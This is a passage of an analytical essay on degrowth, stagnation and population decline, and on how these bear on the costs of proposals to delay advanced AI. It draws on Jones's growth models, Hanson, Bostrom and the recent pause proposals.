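Degrowth writers go further than Daly and want rich countries to use much less energy and material. Hickel, an economic anthropologist, argues that degrowth, unlike a recession, would be planned and would reduce inequality. Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025) write in *Post-growth* that lower GDP is a probable result of using fewer resources but not a goal in itself.

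Degrowth advocates mainly argue that rich countries can't cut environmental damage fast enough while growing, that extra income adds little to wellbeing there, and that people can live well on less if governments share resources fairly and provide good public services. The last claim is hard to test on whole countries because, according to *Investigating the path to degrowth on the island of Ikaria, Greece*, researchers have found no nation that achieves high social outcomes while staying within planetary limits.

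The evidence for the first premise is stronger for materials than for carbon. Kallis and his co-authors report that no study has found a sustained fall in material use while GDP grew. But several rich countries did cut carbon emissions while growing between 2005 and 2015, even counting the emissions from making their imports. Kallis and his co-authors reply that those countries were growing slowly and that the cuts were too small. Britain would have to cut emissions by 10 percent a year to stay within what they consider its fair share of the remaining carbon budget.

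How much an economy would have to shrink to cut emissions depends on how fast it can reduce carbon per unit of output. If emissions must fall by 10 percent a year and carbon per unit of output can fall by only 4 percent, output has to shrink by about 6 percent a year, which would halve it in 11 years. If carbon per unit of output can fall by 10 percent a year, output need not shrink. The environmental scientist Rikard Warlenius criticises Hickel for assuming a maximum of 4 percent, according to Cliffipedia's copy of a Wikipedia article. Cheaper clean energy would weaken the climate argument for degrowth, but the concerns about materials and wildlife would remain.

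### Does growth outweigh everything else?

Tyler Cowen gives the most ambitious defence of growth in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), arguing that small differences in growth rates compound into enormous differences in income. He calculates that if the American economy had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were. Richer societies also tend to be healthier and freer, and he sees no reason to care less about people just because they will live later. He concludes that governments should maximise sustainable growth as long as they respect human rights. His measure of growth includes leisure and the environment, so his view is closer to Daly's than it sounds.

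Cowen's conclusion depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, long-run growth matters more than almost anything else. Some economists represent faster diminishing returns with the formula −1/income. If wellbeing follows that formula, a civilization that stopped growing at twice today's income would still get half of the wellbeing that unlimited growth could add.

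It also matters whether growth can compound indefinitely. If ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues' data suggest, a single policy improvement raises growth only for a while. Income ends up permanently higher than it would have been, but the gap doesn't keep widening as it does in Cowen's comparison with Mexico.

### Do tolerance and democracy need growth?

The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that rising living standards make societies more tolerant, fair and democratic. He accepts that richer people are not much happier, because they get used to what they have, but in *Economic Growth and the Moral Society* he draws a different lesson from this than Daly does. People compare their income both with what they used to have and with what others have. When most people are doing better than they used to, they care less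 about staying ahead of their neighbours and have less reason to resent minorities or immigrants. On this theory, a country that stops growing becomes less tolerant, however rich it is.

Thiel argues that democracies work by compromise, and that compromise is easier when every group can have a share of new wealth. Without growth, one group can gain only at another's expense.

Hanson instead argues in *Stasis is illiberal* that competition between countries restrains elites, who always want to suppress their rivals. A country that censors critics and protects established firms falls behind others that innovate. If innovation nearly stops everywhere, that penalty disappears. He cites ancient Greece and Rome, which became less liberal as their populations fell. Those societies also suffered wars and epidemics, so it is hard to say how much a lack of innovation contributed. A reader objected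 that freedom may mostly be a cause of innovation, not a result of it, and that small countries such as Iceland are very liberal although they innovate far less in total than large illiberal ones.

Friedman's evidence is mostly historical. A review from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth mentions Japan in the 1930s, where rising unemployment and falling incomes contributed to political assassinations. The main exception is the United States in the same decade, when the Great Depression led to the New Deal rather than dictatorship. Friedman discusses this case at length and concedes that growth is "hardly the only influence" on political development, as The American Prospect's review, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), notes. A 2006 review with the same title in the Journal of Markets & Morality finds his evidence considerable but not all convincing.

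In one of his later examples, however, disappointing growth helped to bring down a dictatorship. Friedman (2007), in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy*, writes that the Soviet Union collapsed partly because its people realised how far they had fallen behind the West. Their living standards in 1990 were a third of American ones. Perhaps disappointing growth weakens whatever kind of government is in power.

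Statistical studies give Friedman limited support. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Acemoglu and three co-authors found that richer countries are more democratic, but countries whose incomes rise faster are no more likely to become democratic. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich democracies. Far-right parties gained about 30 percent more votes after financial crises, but ordinary recessions had no similar effect. Sudden financial collapse therefore seems more dangerous to democracy than slow growth.

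Japan has had slow growth for more than thirty years and is still a peaceful democracy. Italy is still a democracy too, though populist parties took power there in 2018 after two decades of flat incomes. Neither example shows what would happen if growth stopped permanently worldwide.

Friedman defines growth as a rising standard of living for the clear majority of citizens, so even if he is right, not every increase in GDP would help. If AI doubled GDP but most of the gain went to the owners of data centres, his theory would give no reason to expect a more tolerant society.

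### Could poor countries still catch up?

If the discovery of new technology slowed almost to nothing, most people alive today could still become richer, because poor countries could adopt the technology that rich ones already use. Income per person in India is about an eighth of the American level after adjusting for lower prices there. If American income stopped rising and India's grew by 5 percent a year, India would catch up in about 43 years. At 3 percent, it would take about 70. If every country reached today's American income per person, average world income would rise to about three and a half times its current level.

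But many countries have had access to foreign technology for decades without catching up, because they lacked capital, schools or reliable government. Some of what poor countries need also doesn't exist yet, such as a highly effective malaria vaccine or crops that tolerate extreme heat. And if Daly and the degrowth writers are right about physical limits, the whole world can't consume as Americans do now unless someone invents much cleaner technology.

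### Would fewer people help the environment?

A smaller population would eventually put less pressure on nature, but Kuruc argues that the decline would come too late to help the climate. In his simulation, an immediate return to replacement fertility makes the world less than 0.1 °C warmer by 2200 than population decline would, even with high emissions and nearly 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. The difference reaches a third of a degree only if heavy emissions continue throughout the 22nd century, and warming then reaches about 6 °C even with the smaller population.

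A smaller population would also have more land and minerals per person, but Kuruc expects this to make little difference to incomes. Over the past fifty years, owners of natural resources have received only 2.5 to 7.5 percent of the world's income. From this he estimates that a population 1 percent smaller would make each person about 0.05 percent richer. But with fewer taxpayers, each would have to pay more for projects whose total cost doesn't depend on population, such as building a sea wall or removing a given amount of carbon dioxide from the air.

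Kuruc's resource estimate relies on market prices, which leave out anything nobody owns, so clearing a forest for farmland counts as a gain whatever happens to the animals in it. Daly and Mill both valued wild places for their own sake, and Mill added that people need solitude. Kuruc concedes that limits on fishing, for instance, would be easier to bear if fewer people shared the catch. His case is strong on climate and income but weaker on wildlife, because a much smaller population in 2200 could help wildlife considerably if people left the land alone.

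### Can pensions and public debt adjust?

Pensions can adjust, but at a cost. Suppose everyone works from 20 to 65 and lives to 85, and workers pay for pensions worth half the average wage. The table shows the results once the share of people at each age stops changing.

| Population change per year | Workers per pensioner | Share of pay needed for pensions | Retirement age that keeps the share at 22% |
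|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | 3.1 | 16% | 60 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 22% | 65 |
| −0.5% | 1.9 | 26% | 67 |
| −1% | 1.6 | 31% | 69 |

When a population goes from growing 1 percent a year to shrinking 1 percent a year, the burden on workers of supporting retirees nearly doubles. It then stops rising, even though the population keeps shrinking, because the ratio of old to young stays the same. A country shrinking by 1 percent a year could have the same burden as a country with a stable population if people retired four years later, at 69. Later retirement is unpopular but possible, and it doesn't require AI. Health care for the old would add to the burden. Geruso and Spears note that immigration might also help one country's pension system, but it can't help the whole world.

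Public debt is more sensitive to growth, because governments repay it out of total output rather than output per person. To keep debt from rising as a share of the economy, a government needs, before interest payments, a surplus of

debt × (interest rate − growth rate of total output)

Suppose a government's debt equals one year's output and the interest rate after inflation is 1.5 percent. If incomes grow by 1.5 percent a year and the population by 0.5 percent, the government can run a deficit of 0.5 percent of output before interest payments and keep its debt steady relative to output. If incomes grow by 0.5 percent and the population shrinks by 1 percent, it needs a surplus of 2 percent. Making up the difference of 2.5 percent of output would take large spending cuts or tax increases, though wealthy countries have managed adjustments of that size before. Interest rates might also fall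 as populations age, as they did in Japan, which would make the debt easier to manage.

Thiel is right that budgets are based on expected growth, but governments can rewrite them. The danger is that they will wait until lenders lose confidence and a financial crisis follows. Funke and his co-authors found that such crises are bad for democracy.

### Are fewer lives a loss?

The discussion so far concerns the people who will exist. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is bad for fewer people to exist.

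On the total view, the best future is the one with the most wellbeing added up over everyone who ever lives. If most lives are good, each life that never happens is a loss, and a dwindling population is a very large loss. The usual objection is that the total view implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

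The average view avoids this by counting only wellbeing per person. On this view, the Empty Planet is no tragedy so long as those who remain live well. But the view implies that adding a happy person makes the world worse if everyone else is slightly happier than that person, which few people believe.

Others hold that something can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Jan Narveson, who defended such a view, wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. People who are never born don't suffer from missing out, so on this view fewer births matter only for their effects on others, such as couples who wanted children and couldn't afford them. If applied strictly, the principle also makes it hard to object to stagnation. Slow growth changes who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born two centuries into a stagnant world would not have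 existed in a richer one. They can't complain that stagnation made them worse off. Most philosophers take this as a reason to reject the strict version.

Daly (2018), in *Envisioning a successful steady-state economy*, takes a position surprisingly close to the total view. He argues that more people are better than fewer, but not if they are all alive at the same time. He wanted as many people as possible to live, over the whole of history, with enough for a good life. This goal favours a modest, lasting population over a large one that exhausts the Earth, but it also counts strongly against endless decline. If a population of 10 billion shrinks by 1 percent a year, the future contains about 12.5 billion more lives of 80 years each. A steady population of 2 billion that lasted 10,000 years would contain 250 billion.

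On the total view, whether the population stabilises matters much more than whether it does so at 2 billion or 10 billion. AI that did research could keep incomes rising for a shrinking population, but it would not add the missing lives unless it also led people to have more children.

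## Does population decline act fast enough to count against a delay of AI?

A delay of a few years would end before population decline had much effect on the supply of ideas. If the population shrank by 1 percent a year, income per person after two years would be only 0.02 percent lower than with a constant population, according to Jones's equation. After a century, it would be 10 percent lower. Proposals to delay AI range from a two-week delay to a ban with no end date, and population decline counts far more against the longer ones.

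### What people have proposed

In March 2023, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and many others signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. No leading laboratory stopped. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense then because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

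Amodei now wants companies to improve their models more slowly while they continue to train them. He believes that spending "an extra year or two" on safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His main proposal for slowing it is that companies be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend this period. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

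These steps would delay AI by months at most. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, and that the 14 days would postpone it by about four weeks. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also finds 14 days absurdly short. If six more generations of Claude separate today's models from dangerous ones, as he supposes, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

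More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed a letter on the same subject. Fist and Khan explain in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the signatories want governments to help develop the tools a slowdown would need. The signatories do not ask for any particular delay.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a delay of about ten years. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, companies stop developing new models in 2029 but keep running existing ones, and by 2035 AI at the level of top human experts has already taken over about 85 percent of work. If that forecast were even roughly right, a shortage of human researchers would hardly matter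 during the last years of the delay.

Other proposals have no fixed length. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend a worldwide ban on frontier AI, with monitoring and strict enforcement, in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*. Yudkowsky had argued in TIME in 2023 that a pause was not enough. If the halt had to wait for the more intelligent researchers he hopes for, it would last about thirty years, because children selected as embryos would have to grow up first.

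### What Jones's equation implies

Suppose a delay starts today and AI does no research until it ends. TFP initially grows by 1 percent a year, and the population begins shrinking by 1 percent a year at once. Ideas get harder to find at the rate that fits Bloom and colleagues' evidence, with β at 3 and λ at 1, which makes γ, Jones's measure of how strongly scale raises income, equal to 1/3. After 20 years, income per person as a multiple of its starting level is

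shrinking population: [1 + 3(1 − e^(−0.2))]^(1/3) = 1.1558

constant population: [1 + 0.03 × 20]^(1/3) = 1.1696

steady 1 percent growth: e^(0.2) = 1.2214

The first number divided by the second is 0.988, a shortfall of 1.2 percent. Divided by the third, it is 0.946, a shortfall of 5.4 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other delays. All these figures were calculated for this report from Jones's equation, and he did not publish them.

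| Length of delay | Income growth with a shrinking population | Shortfall against a constant population | Shortfall against steady 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.9% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| 10 years | 8.7% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 20 years | 16% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| 50 years | 30% | 4.5% | 21% |
| 100 years | 43% | 10% | 48% |

The two-year shortfall is tiny because few people are missing and the loss of their ideas has had little time to add up. Over the two years, the population is on average 1 percent smaller than it would otherwise be, so it produces about 1 percent less new knowledge. Income would have grown by about 2 percent in that time, so the shortfall is about 1 percent of 2 percent, or 0.02 percent. Doubling a short delay roughly quadruples the shortfall, because twice as many people are missing for twice as long.

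Most of the shortfall against steady growth arises because research input stops growing by the 3 percent a year that steady growth needs, not because the population shrinks. If the population stays constant and there is no other source of researchers, income after 20 years is 4.2 percent below the steady path. The shrinking population accounts for only the remaining 1.2 points.

The choice of β matters much more for long delays than for short ones. If ideas did not get harder to find, a shrinking population would leave income 31 percent below that of a constant population after a century, instead of 10 percent. After two years, the shortfall would be 0.02 percent in either case.

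The calculation's simplifications mostly exaggerate the loss. The world's population is still growing, and the UN expects it to reach 10.0 billion in 2060, which implies average growth of about 0.55 percent a year. At that rate, income after a 20-year delay would be about 0.7 percent higher than with a constant population, so population growth would slightly reduce the loss from waiting. The calculation also assumes that a constant share of people do research. If research employment kept growing by 3 percent a year, as it did after 2003 in the rich countries, China and Russia combined, there would be no shortfall against steady growth.

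Existing AI would also remain in use during most of the proposed delays, and any research it did would reduce the shortfall further. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that today's models alone could still transform science and medicine, and Semafor's *View* predicts that they could sustain years of innovation and growth. National productivity figures do not yet support either prediction.

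Jones's model may miss a loss of research capacity because it assumes that everyone produces ideas, including children and pensioners. Real research depends on people of working age, whose numbers in some countries are falling much faster than the total population.

### Fewer workers and tighter budgets

An opponent of delay can reply that the supply of new ideas could weaken well before the world's population peaks. By UNESCO's rates, China and South Korea together have nearly 3 million of the world's roughly 10 million researchers. China's working-age population has been shrinking since the mid-2010s. About 18 million children were born there in 2016 and about 8 million in 2025, so the number of Chinese people turning 25 will fall by more than half between 2041 and 2050. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that young people innovate more, and that innovation is probably lower in Africa, the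 last region with high fertility.

This is a good reason to worry before the population peak that the UN projects for the 2080s, but it doesn't mean a short delay would do much harm. If the number of people able to do research shrank by 2 percent a year everywhere, twice the rate in the table, the shortfall against a constant population would be 0.04 percent after two years and 2.2 percent after twenty. The small Chinese generations are also still children, and a five-year delay starting now would end long before any of them could join a laboratory.

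Public budgets come under pressure sooner. Suppose a government's debt equals one year's output, and a shrinking workforce lowers the growth of total output by one percentage point. If the government doesn't change its budget, the ratio of debt to output rises by about one extra percentage point each year, or five points over a five-year delay. In Japan, where public debt is more than twice annual output, the same slowdown would add over ten points. Lenders might become reluctant to lend to such a country well before anyone noticed a shortage of ideas.

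A delay would cause the loss, though, only if the postponed AI would have raised output during those years by more than existing AI could. That might be true of robots that can nurse or build, but the loss would then come from having too few workers, not too few discoveries.

### Hanson's deadline

Hanson thinks the world has a limited amount of innovation left before a long pause, about 73 years' worth on his middle assumptions. If developing human-level AI takes most of it, there is little time for a delay. This objection doesn't depend on how much income the world loses during a delay.

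Hanson's figures can be used to estimate how far a delay could then set back human-level AI. The estimate assumes that progress towards human-level AI is proportional to innovation in general, that a delay starting now stops this progress completely for ten years, and that the economy grows for another 30 years and then halves every 60. The table gives the number of years until human-level AI arrives. These numbers are again this report's calculations, not Hanson's.

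| Innovation that AI still needs | Without a delay | With a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years' worth | 20 | 26 |
| 60 years' worth | 100 | 111 |
| 70 years' worth | 208 | 258 |
| 73 years' worth | about 410 | never |

In the first row, the delay sets progress back only six years, because the economy is larger and innovates faster when work resumes. In the third row, it sets progress back fifty years, because the world has to make up the lost progress when its economy has shrunk to a small fraction of its peak. In the last row, the delay becomes permanent.

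Hanson is therefore right that a short delay could do enormous damage, but only if AI requires almost exactly as much innovation as the world has left. If it required 60 years' worth, the ten-year delay would postpone AI by about 12 years. If it required more than 73 years' worth, AI would never arrive, with or without the delay.

The ordinary loss from a delay is also larger if AI is still far off. By Jones's equation, a 20-year delay that began after 50 years of population decline would add 2.3 percentage points to the shortfall relative to a constant population, about twice as much as a delay that began today.

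Progress in 2026 makes it harder to believe that AI is so far away. In January, Amodei predicted that AI would be as capable as all humans within two years, according to Fortune (2026). In September, he wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* forecasts that companies will build AI smarter than people within 1 to 10 years.

None of these forecasters is neutral, since Amodei sells AI and the AI Futures Project exists because its members think superintelligence is near. Fortune judges that Amodei has been largely accurate about when certain capabilities would arrive but less accurate about their effects. Hanson needs not only a clever model but also machines cheap and versatile enough to replace people throughout the economy. AI agents still do poorly at research that requires judgement, and general-purpose robots may be decades away.

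But the forecasts could be badly wrong and population decline would still leave time for a delay. If human-level AI took ten times as long as Amodei expects, it would arrive around 2046, before the world's population peaks even in the UN's low scenario. A further ten-year delay would end at about the time of the earliest forecast peaks, when, on Hanson's theory, innovation would be close to its highest rate. Anyone who expects AI within a decade or two can still oppose a pause for other reasons, but not on the grounds that a shrinking population would soon make AI impossible to build.

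### Delays that outlast their term

Opponents of a pause can also doubt that it would end on time. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power stations until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of the most radioactive waste. Nearly fifty years later the government had not approved one, and the ban was still in force. But biologists did end a pause they began in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February they decided to resume most of them under safety rules.

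The October 2025 statement resembles the Californian law because nobody can say when or whether its two conditions would be met. Amodei's waiting period starts at two or three months, but the agency in charge could lengthen it substantially. If a two-year delay turned into a fifty-year one, the shortfall against a constant population would rise from 0.02 to 4.5 percent, or higher if the population shrank faster.

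A government would at least have plenty of warning. Officials deciding in 2030 whether to extend a pause could count the children already born to see how many people could become researchers over the next twenty years. It is less certain that they would act on those numbers, since governments have done so little about falling births so far. That doubt is a weak objection to a 60-day waiting period but a much stronger one to a ban with no end date.

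## How much do stagnation and decline add to the cost of delaying AI?

Delaying AI can cost the world in two ways. People wait longer for whatever good AI would do, and the delay might never end. If W is the gains forgone while waiting, q is the chance that the delay becomes permanent, and L is the further loss if it does, then

expected cost of delay = W + qL

Falling births hardly change W when the delay is short. Jones's equation implies that they lower income by only about 0.02 percent after two years. But they can raise L, because a shrinking world may have no other way to make the progress it gave up. They can also raise q, because a society that has lost many of its engineers and customers may be unable to build AI when it wants to.

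### An example with invented numbers

Consider a two-year delay, and let one unit be the benefit of having advanced AI for one year. In a growing population, people would eventually make many of AI's discoveries themselves, so suppose the loss from never having AI is 100 units. In a shrinking population they would make fewer, so suppose the loss is 200 units. Suppose also that the delay is slightly more likely to become permanent in a shrinking population.

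| | Growing population | Shrinking population |
|---|---|---|
| Gains forgone in two years (W) | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that the delay becomes permanent (q) | 1% | 1.1% |
| Further loss if it does (L) | 100 | 200 |
| Expected cost (W + qL) | 3 | 4.2 |

Here a shrinking population adds 40 percent to the cost of delay, mostly through L. But L is multiplied by q, so its effect depends on how large q is. If q were a tenth as large in both columns, the shrinking population would add only about 6 percent. If L were a hundred times as large, qL would far exceed the gains forgone, and almost nothing except q would matter. Disagreements about whether stagnation makes delay costly are therefore mostly about L and q.

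### Stagnation as a lasting catastrophe

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the best-known argument for a large L in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares humanity to a climber partway up a cliff, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is. A civilization that stops advancing might remain able to engineer pandemics without having good defences against them. Each year would bring a small risk of disaster, and the risks would add up over many centuries. MacAskill allows that stagnation could end, since a single culture returning to growth might be enough to restart progress.

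Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put a similar argument into mathematics. Let δ be the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that human activity causes extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. If technology stops changing, δ stays constant, and the chance of surviving for t years is

S = e^(−δt)

If humanity faces a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, it has a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. Some argue that going back to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

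If later technology brings the hazard rate down towards zero, faster progress raises the chance of survival because the world spends less time at high risk. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, catastrophe eventually comes at any speed of progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the rate to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they give up more consumption for safety. In the newest version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

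Their result depends on conditions that a delay of AI may not meet. It applies when all technologies speed up or slow down together. In one of their examples, speeding up the dangerous technologies without the protective ones reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. Delaying frontier AI while work on vaccines and disease detection continues would not be a general slowdown of this kind. The result is also clearest when the danger comes from technologies that already exist. If the danger comes from developing new technologies, each one is a separate gamble. Faster growth then only brings the gambles forward, while stagnation lowers the total risk by avoiding the later ones. Building superintelligence for the first time looks much like one of these gambles. Slower research would therefore prolong some dangers and prevent others, and which effect is larger depends on how much of the danger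 comes from existing technologies.

Some people who give great weight to the distant future go further and count never building advanced AI as a catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe to include the permanent destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction. On this view, permanent stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction. If humanity lived much as it does now for another 100,000 years and then died in a volcanic winter, it would have achieved a tiny fraction of what a civilization spread across many stars could.

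But a population that lasts 100,000 years can't have been shrinking all that time. Even a decline of 0.1 percent a year would reduce 10 billion people to one in about 23,000 years. A surviving population must have stabilised, and in Jones's equation a stable population never stops making discoveries. If it settled at a tenth of today's size, income per person would be nearly seven times today's level after 100,000 years. That growth is extremely slow and may not be enough to reach other stars, but unlike extinction, it leaves a great deal of time in which somebody could decide to build AI.

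Delaying AI can still be justified even if stagnation is as bad as extinction. If both are enormously bad, the gains forgone while waiting are negligible by comparison. A delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction from AI by more than it raises the risk of everything else that could ruin the future. Suppose a ten-year delay carries a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, or about 1 percent in total, and a 1 percent chance of becoming permanent. It would have to cut the risk from AI by more than about 2 percentage points. Someone who thinks ten years of safety research would cut that risk from 10 percent to 5 percent should therefore favour the delay.

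### Eventually or soon

Stagnation and population decline are reasons to have AI eventually, but not necessarily soon. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord asks whether moving every kind of progress forward by a year would produce a lasting gain. The answer depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose life has a quality of 1 today and will reach 10 by the time humanity ends. If an outside event such as an asteroid ends humanity on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at quality 1 with an extra year at quality 10. If humanity's own technology causes the end, the end also comes a year sooner. People then reach the good years earlier, but they lose a year at quality 1 without gaining one at quality 10.

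Delaying everything by one year has the opposite effect. It removes a year at quality 10 if the end date is fixed and adds a year at quality 1 if it isn't. Ord doesn't say which case is more likely. He stresses that he is not arguing against progress, and writes that his analysis does not directly undermine the claim that progress is better than stasis. So his analysis casts doubt on W, at least for anyone who counts all generations equally, but not on L. This is a problem for anyone who argues that we should hurry because stagnation would be bad.

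People alive now have a simpler reason to want AI soon, because they could die before it arrives. They would have this reason even if birth rates were high everywhere.

### How much risk would growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what risk of human extinction would be worth taking to get the benefits of AI. His main comparison is between never using AI and accepting a one-time risk of extinction to raise annual growth in consumption per person from 2 percent to 10 percent.

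How much stagnation and decline add to the cost of delay depends mostly on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year.

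The result also depends on how fast the economy would grow without AI, so stagnation justifies taking more risk. The table gives the highest acceptable risk. Jones published the top row, and the other rows come from putting slower growth into his formula.

| Growth without AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 1% a year | 40% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| None | 44% | 12% | 7.0% |

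Even infinite consumption would not change this much when γ is 2 or 3, though at 1.01 it would raise the acceptable risk in the top row from 35 to 93 percent. For any γ above 1, if AI brings infinite consumption but has no effect on death rates, the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

Here δ* is a one-time risk, v is the value of a year of life (6), g₀ is growth without AI, and r is the rate at which Jones discounts the future, including mortality (2 percent). With γ at 2 and g₀ at 2 percent, δ* is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1 percent. If the economy would not grow without AI, δ* doubles to 14.3 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a later model, in which a planner tolerates very little extinction risk when γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

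But total stagnation starting today is much worse than anything population decline would cause. A fairer test uses the growth paths from Jones's work on population, with γ at 2 and growth starting at 1 percent a year. The highest acceptable risk is 7.3 percent if growth without AI stays at 1 percent forever, 9.0 percent if ideas get harder to find and the population stays constant, and 9.5 percent if the population also shrinks by 1 percent a year from now on. Population decline therefore raises the acceptable risk by about half a percentage point.

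Longer lives justify far more risk in Jones's model. If AI also halved the death rate, the 4.9 percent in the top row would become 29 percent, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. The model therefore gives a stronger argument against caution based on medicine than on population.

Jones compares using AI with never using it, so his thresholds apply to a permanent halt. He notes that waiting while safety research lowers the risk may be best, but he leaves this option out of the model. If the acceptable risk is 9.5 percent and the actual risk is 8 percent, using AI is better than never using it. But waiting two years may be better than building it this year if the extra work would lower the risk to 4 percent.

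### What could make a delay permanent?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models waiting but counts only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Waiting loses many years of life on those assumptions, but he still often recommends it. If AI launched today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety work cuts that risk by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay is about eight months.

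His main calculation leaves out q, the chance each year that the delay becomes permanent, although he discusses it elsewhere in the paper. If q were 1 percent, the best delay in the 50 percent case would drop from 9.4 years to about 7, and in the 20 percent case it would be best not to wait at all.

Bostrom warns that a pause, sold as brief, could harden into what he calls a "permaban". Officials might find a reason to put off the launch each time the date came round, as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks the danger depends on who imposes the pause:

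- A company that pauses because it is ahead of its rivals will start again when they catch up.
- A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a popular movement against AI rather than a technical judgement.
- A strictly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, since nobody anywhere could carry on the work.

Supporters of a pause face a dilemma because loose enforcement leaves room for secret projects, while strict enforcement removes the competition that would otherwise end the pause. A fixed end date or a required government vote to renew the pause would help, though governments can change both.

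Some halts have been brief, like the one on recombinant DNA experiments, and others have lasted, like California's ban on new nuclear plants. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, then resumed in 2017 under a new review process. Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and has restarted more than a dozen since 2015. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and has not reopened any. These cases are too few to estimate q, and AI differs from all of them because more money and military power are at stake, which makes a permanent worldwide halt harder to sustain.

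Governments can also lose the ability to resume work they have stopped, though they can sometimes recover it. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a classified material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process survived and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Engineers eventually worked out how to make it again, but the problem caused a delay of at least a year and cost tens of millions of dollars.

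Population decline could make such losses more common. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, has a total fertility rate below 1. But a country can still make chips with a workforce a few percent smaller, and most proposed delays would leave existing AI in use, so the factories would still have customers. A ban that also closed the chip factories and lasted two generations would put this expertise at much greater risk. By then the engineers would have died, the companies would be gone, and a smaller economy would have to pay the fixed costs of rebuilding the industry.

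Ageing may even lower q. In Bostrom's analysis, old and ill people gain most from an early launch because they are the least able to wait. If they voted on that interest, an older electorate would be more eager to end a pause. Bostrom cautions that people don't always see or state their interests this way, so this is a weak reason to expect a low q. The reasons for expecting population decline to raise q within a few years are about as weak.

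### Is the pessimism about research consistent?

The case for a large L depends on pessimism about human research, and that pessimism should apply to the rest of the argument too.

AI would face the same shortage of easy discoveries as human researchers. If ideas get harder to find at the rate that fits Bloom and colleagues' evidence, doubling income takes about eight times as much research in total as people have ever done, and raising it tenfold takes a thousand times as much. Machines might supply that, so it's consistent to think both that ideas are getting harder to find and that AI would help. But the less there is left to discover, the less AI can add and the smaller L becomes. L stays large only if the problem is too few researchers rather than too few remaining discoveries.

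The hope that growth will bring safety also depends on research. In an earlier version of the growth model, Aschenbrenner warned that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if the returns to research diminish rapidly.

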